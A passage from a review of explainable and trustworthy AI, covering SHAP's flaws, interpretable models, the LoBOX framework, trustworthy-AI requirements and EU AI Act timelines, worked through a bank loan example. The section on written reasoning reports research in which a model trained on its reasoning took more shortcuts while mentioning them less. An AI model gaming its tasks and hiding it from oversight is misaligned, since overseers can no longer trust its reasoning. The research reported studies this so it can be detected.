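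Marques-Silva and his co-authors want to repair the method rather than abandon it. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) proposed a new definition of the scores, and the 2026 paper reviews ways of computing corrected ones. The correction bases the scores on logical guarantees instead of average outputs. In the two-input example, a rule that gives credit only when the known inputs guarantee the output would give all the credit to A and none to B.

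Marques-Silva also joined Weber, Johs and colleagues in writing a broader critique of the field. *XAI is in trouble* attributes the field's problems to the difficulty of working across disciplines and to a lack of scientific rigour. The proofs about SHAP are narrower, and a reader can accept them without accepting that diagnosis.

### Reasons that a model writes itself

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which appears to explain the answer without a separate method. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic questioned how faithful this text is. An analysis by Google has since shown how training can make it less faithful.

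Google analysed an existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The results concern shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well on a task without doing it as intended. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

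Anyone judging the model by its written reasoning would have thought its behaviour was improving. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The first run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages do not describe the models Google has released. They do show that a model trained on how its explanations look can learn to leave things out.

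### Choosing the model

Rudin draws two possible policies from her argument. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The milder one would require an organisation that introduced a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The bank would have to build a rule list and publish the accuracy of both models. The milder policy has an advantage when the rule list is slightly less accurate, because regulators could see the size of the gap and judge whether it justified the black box.

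Rudin names credit scoring as a possible area for the stricter policy. She warns that applying it too broadly could drive companies away from useful work. Companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits if a free rule list made the predictions instead. Interpretable models also take more computation and knowledge of the field to build, and many organisations have no staff who can build them. Rudin answers that in high-stakes settings a flawed model costs more than the analysts' time.

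The survey's advice on choosing a model is close to this position. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues repeat David Leslie's advice, from his 2019 guide to AI ethics and safety, to consider standard interpretable models first, and they cite Rudin as holding a similar view. Under this advice, developers should select a black box only when its superior modelling abilities best fit the problem. They should then check whether explanation tools can offset its risks to ethics, fairness and safety.

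Rudin asks for more than the guidance, which does not require developers to show that they tried an interpretable model and that it performed worse. The guidance also treats post-hoc explanation as a safeguard, but that safeguard's reliability depends on how faithful the explanations are to the model.

In *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, Moshkovitz, Srinivas, Rudin and colleagues argue that explanations rarely influence real work and that people often generate them and then discard them. They blame a lack of established methods for building explanations into systems where humans make decisions, and they want researchers to work on such foundations before inventing more techniques.

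Herrera, who co-wrote the survey, has since taken a different approach. In *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, he and Calderón (2025) argue that full transparency is often impossible and that institutions can manage the opacity that remains. Their framework, LoBOX, has three stages. Developers first remove avoidable opacity, such as poor documentation or confusing interfaces. They then set limits on the use of models that even experts can't follow, and use tools such as SHAP and LIME to approximate how those models reach decisions. Finally, trust shifts to institutions that audit the system, oversee its use and let people challenge its decisions.

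Herrera and Calderón compare this to vaccines, which people can trust without knowing the biochemistry because they trust the public health system. In their radiology example, a hospital uses a model that nobody can interpret to help find abnormalities in chest X-rays. The hospital does not let the model work on its own, it documents each diagnostic decision, and patients can consult a human expert. Del Ser has taken a related view. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) treats explainability as one technical requirement within a system that must also be open to audit.

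LoBOX only partly answers Rudin. A right of appeal protects the refused applicant better than an explanation alone, because it applies even when the explanation is wrong. But an appeal is harder to win if the bank has given the wrong reason, and the framework's second stage uses SHAP, whose scores can point to the wrong reason. LoBOX also treats the opacity of a complex model as irreducible, whereas Rudin would first ask whether the bank needed a complex model. None of the strategies that Herrera and Calderón list for the three stages includes checking this, so the bank could follow them all without testing a rule list on its own applicants.

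## Whether requirements for trustworthy AI can be put into practice

Herrera and Calderón propose shifting trust to institutions that audit AI systems, but this helps the refused applicant only if the auditors know what to check. In *Connecting the Dots in Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez, Del Ser and colleagues tried to explain how to get from published ethical principles to AI systems that can be audited. Three of the paper's six authors, Díaz-Rodríguez, Del Ser and Herrera, had co-written the 2020 survey. In April 2026 Tecnalia's research portal listed 525 Scopus citations for the 2023 paper, about a twentieth as many as for the survey.

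### Four axes and seven requirements

The term "trustworthy AI" comes from guidelines published in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission had set up. Under the guidelines, AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and meet seven requirements. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues treat these requirements as one of four axes in a wider view of trustworthy AI.

Another axis consists of principles from bodies such as UNESCO and from the European expert group, whose four principles are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explainability. A philosophical axis includes the question of whether AI deserves so much attention compared with climate change and poverty. The remaining axis is risk-based regulation, as in the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft in 2023. The draft banned some uses of AI, put strict duties on high-risk uses and left most others almost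 unregulated.

The paper explains what each of the seven requirements means, why it matters and how developers might meet it. The table summarizes these explanations.

| Requirement | What | Why | How (examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can supervise and override the system | Manipulation threatens autonomy | A person able to intervene in every decision |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system withstands errors and attacks | Conditions change after release | Detecting shifts in the data |
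| Privacy and data governance | Personal data stays protected | Models can infer religion or sexual orientation | Adding random noise to data |
| Transparency | The right information reaches each audience | People need to know a system's limits | Record-keeping, LIME |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to all | Biased data can harm vulnerable groups | Correcting data, training or outputs |
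| Societal and environmental wellbeing | AI benefits present and future generations | Training large models uses much energy | Carbon calculators, smaller models |
| Accountability | Someone answers for the results | People need a remedy for wrong decisions | Audits, procedures for redress |

The "how" entries are mostly techniques and don't specify a level of performance. Robustness comes closest to having a scale, with six levels from 0 to 5. A system at level 4 is proven robust to all known risks, and level 5 adds human values and user feedback. The paper says high-risk applications should aim for level 5. Credit scoring was on the draft act's high-risk list, so the bank would have to aim for more than proven robustness to all known risks, but the paper gives no test for whether a system has reached level 5.

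### From trustworthy AI to a responsible AI system

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues treat trustworthy AI as a broader idea than responsible AI, though people often use the terms as synonyms. They define a responsible AI system as one whose auditability and accountability are ensured throughout its design, development and use, under its specifications and the rules of its field. An audit checks the system against the rules of its sector (such as banking law), the rules for AI in general, and the specifications for that application. Accountability then determines who is liable for decisions based on the system's output.

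The paper does not distinguish consistently between responsible AI and trustworthy AI. It says that robustness and sustainability are not relevant to responsibility, but a few paragraphs later it describes responsible AI systems as ones that meet the requirements for trustworthy AI and comply with the law. The draft act required high-risk systems to be robust, so the law would require the bank's model to be robust even under the narrower definition.

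The authors expect much of the auditing to happen in regulatory sandboxes, where a company tests a system under a regulator's supervision. Before release, the sandbox would be used to check that the system conforms to the rules. Afterwards, it would help the authorities collect information about how the system performs on the market. The authors admit that sandboxes are "still far from maturity". They say nobody has yet designed guidelines that make audits fast and effective, or developed high-risk systems that have been through the necessary audits.

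Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues take their practical case from healthcare, using a blueprint by the Coalition for Health AI, an outside group. The blueprint organises the work into mapping, measuring and managing risks, and governing the whole process. It also lists values for medical AI, including usefulness, safety, fairness and privacy. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues match these values to the seven requirements and find that some parts of the requirements, such as environmental wellbeing and reproducibility, have no explicit counterpart. They take this as support for their view that different fields need different degrees of compliance. However, they only compare the two lists and do not audit any hospital system. They also note that the steps for a particular field "often remain under-specified".

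### An audit of the loan model

Under the principle of explainability, as Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues report it, decisions should be explainable to the people they affect, as far as possible. Where that is not possible, traceability, auditability and open communication about the system's capabilities may serve instead. This is a large exception for a bank that uses a black-box model, because the bank could argue that nobody can explain an individual score and offer good records instead of reasons. How far it may do so depends on the context and on how serious an error would be, and Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues do not discuss how this applies to a refused loan.

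At the next step down, the principle becomes the requirement of transparency, which has three parts.

**Traceability** means keeping track of a system's data, development and deployment. The authors recommend tools that record where data and decisions came from, and they consider blockchain a promising way to guarantee the integrity of training data. An auditor could pick a past refusal, ask for the applicant's data and the version of the model used that day, and run the model again. The record is sound if the model returns the same 40% that appears in the bank's file.

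Explanation is harder to audit. The paper names LIME as one method and cites research on measuring the quality of explanations. Suppose the bank uses LIME to write its refusal letters, and 200 letters tell applicants that paying off a certain amount of debt would lift them to the cut-off. The auditor can reduce the debt by that amount in each file, run the bank's own model and count how many applicants reach the cut-off. If 150 do, the advice was correct in 75% of the letters and wrong for 50 people, some of whom may have paid off a loan for nothing. The paper offers no way to decide how many wrong letters are acceptable. The test would also miss cases where the advice about debt was correct but the applicant's postcode had counted for more.

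**Communication** means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, warning them of its limits and fitting the explanation to what they know. The auditor could ask refused applicants to say in their own words what they would need to change. For systems that interact with users, the authors suggest grading schemes such as the Muir Trust Scale, which covers how far people can predict a system, rely on it and trust it. Again, there is no minimum score. In the loan case, such a scale would measure the wrong thing, because an applicant can fully trust a letter that gives a false reason.

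The paper warns that explanations can mislead an audit through "fairwashing", in which an explanation and a fairness metric create a false impression that a model respects ethical values. An auditor who read the 200 letters without running the model could easily be misled. The paper also concedes that a clear mapping from principles and requirements to protocols that people can automate, verify and audit "does not always exist". In the loan case, the steps from principle to evidence are fairly easy to follow, but they don't establish whether the evidence is good enough.

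### Principles, conflicts and checklists

Morley, Floridi and colleagues described this gap four years earlier in *From What to How* (2019). They pointed to more than 70 documents on AI ethics from the previous three years, which broadly agreed on what AI should be but offered few technical explanations of how to build it. They also cited a survey in which 79% of technology workers wanted practical resources to help with ethical questions. In their view, complexity, subjectivity, a lack of standards and the different possible readings of each principle widen the gap.

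Their criticism predates the 2023 paper but covers the whole genre, including the European guidelines from which the paper takes its requirements. The paper partly addresses this criticism. For example, a developer who wants to protect privacy can read how three different technologies work, but still lacks a way to choose between them and to know when the protection is sufficient.

Meeting one requirement can also make another harder to meet. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that making a system fairer may make it somewhat less accurate, and that adding noise to protect privacy worsens its performance. Fairness can also conflict with privacy. The bank needs to know its applicants' ethnicity to find out whether its model refuses one ethnic group more often than another, but the privacy requirement gives it reason not to hold such data. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues want developers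 to state such trade-offs and assess the risks, and they write that nobody should use a system for which no "risk-free trade-off" can be found. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any system whose requirements conflict, since a trade-off involves accepting some loss.

Lawmakers have addressed this conflict in more detail. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026, extends this permission to organisations that use such systems. A bank that bought its model from another company can therefore also use sensitive data to check the model for bias, if this is strictly necessary.

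Another weakness is that organisations assess their own systems, using a checklist called ALTAI that comes with the European guidelines. Morley and colleagues warn of "ethics bluewashing", which is making misleading claims or taking superficial measures to look more ethical. A checklist that nobody else verifies makes this easy. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues also call for independent bodies to assess systems periodically throughout their lifetime, which would meet the objection if the bodies had criteria to apply. But one step towards certification that they describe, a Spanish seal of quality for AI, was to be voluntary, with self-assessment software among its tools.

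More recent accounts of practice are discouraging, though they rest on expert judgement and lawmakers' experience rather than counts of how many organisations comply. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models for turning trustworthy AI into practice were "far from common practice". The complaint by Moshkovitz and colleagues about discarded explanations is similarly discouraging. The European Union has meanwhile softened one of the act's simplest duties. Organisations originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they have to take measures to support that knowledge. According to the amending regulation, the change was made because a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

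### The 2025 framework

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues returned to the problem in their framework for responsible AI systems. Del Ser is its second author, and four of the six authors had also written the 2023 paper. They keep the earlier definition of a responsible AI system almost word for word and add what should happen before and after an audit.

Before designing a system, developers should define its operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the loan model, these could include the country, the type of loan and the range of incomes in the training data. If the model was trained on data from people earning between €15,000 and €90,000 and someone earning €400,000 applies, it should warn the loan officer that the score is based on little evidence, or give no score.

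The framework also requires that a system that makes decisions at a certain time learn only from data that was available at that time. If the bank trains its model on old applications but includes each applicant's debts from a year after the decision, the model will look very accurate in tests, because debts that grew after the loan are a sign of trouble. It will do worse with new applicants, whose future debts nobody knows. Unlike most of the guidance in the 2023 paper, this rule lets an auditor reach a clear yes or no, by comparing the date of each entry with the date of the decision.

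After release, someone has to monitor the system. If a problem appears, the developers analyse it, reduce the risk and, where necessary, redefine the operating conditions or collect better data. The redesigned system then goes through a new audit. If the bank found that it had sent out wrong letters, it would have to correct them and also submit the changed system for another audit.

These are improvements, but they don't supply the missing standard an explanation must meet to pass. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues repeat the 2020 survey's audience-based definition, which has no accuracy condition. They recommend that the field work towards a list of explanation checks for each high-risk use, but don't provide one for credit. They describe the design of audit metrics as an unsolved challenge and certification as understudied, and they list the same two problems for sandboxes as in 2023.

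### What the AI Act requires

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues wrote that, in the European context, their definition translates into a "required pre-market use" of regulatory sandboxes. This is inconsistent with the same paper's later discussion, where they wrote that the draft act recommended sandboxes and that companies "can" test systems in them.

The adopted act requires governments to set up AI sandboxes, but companies can choose whether to use them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, each member state should have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027. The European Union's amending regulation refers to a testing plan that the company and the authority agree on, gives smaller companies priority access to sandboxes set up by the EU's AI Office, and widens the scope for real-world testing outside sandboxes.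 These provisions would not make sense if every high-risk system had to go through a sandbox. The bank could stay out of the sandbox, but its model would still need a conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system meets the act's requirements.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, still lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as a high-risk use. High-risk systems must meet seven legal requirements, which differ from the seven in the guidelines. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues list the legal requirements as risk management, data quality, activity logs, technical documentation, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy with robustness and security. Environmental wellbeing is not among them. The logs and documents would give the auditor of the loan model solid evidence of traceability, but would help less in checking whether the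 reasons in the letters were true.

The bank does not have to meet these requirements yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses in the same annex of the act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a bank there will have four months to test its model before the requirements apply.

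Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give the EU more time. She objects that the act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. This is almost the opposite of the criticism that its principles are too vague, but both can be right. A demanding duty costs a company more when it is also unclear, because the company has to guess how much effort will satisfy the regulator.

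Governments have begun to coordinate their regulatory sandboxes, including those outside AI. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, describes a non-binding recommendation that the Commission proposed in September 2026 and interprets it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from below. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that member states agreed on common principles on 4 December. The agreement provides some of the cross-border consistency that Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues had asked for, but common principles for running a sandbox do not determine what a credit model must achieve in it.

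Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. Under the act, a high-risk system that conforms to an official European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, so a standard could in principle set a pass mark. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the delay was one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. By late October 2026, the European Parliament's researchers reported that one standard had been published and the rest were in development. The published standard covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, so it can help the bank organise its checks on the 200 letters, but it does not set how many of them may be wrong.
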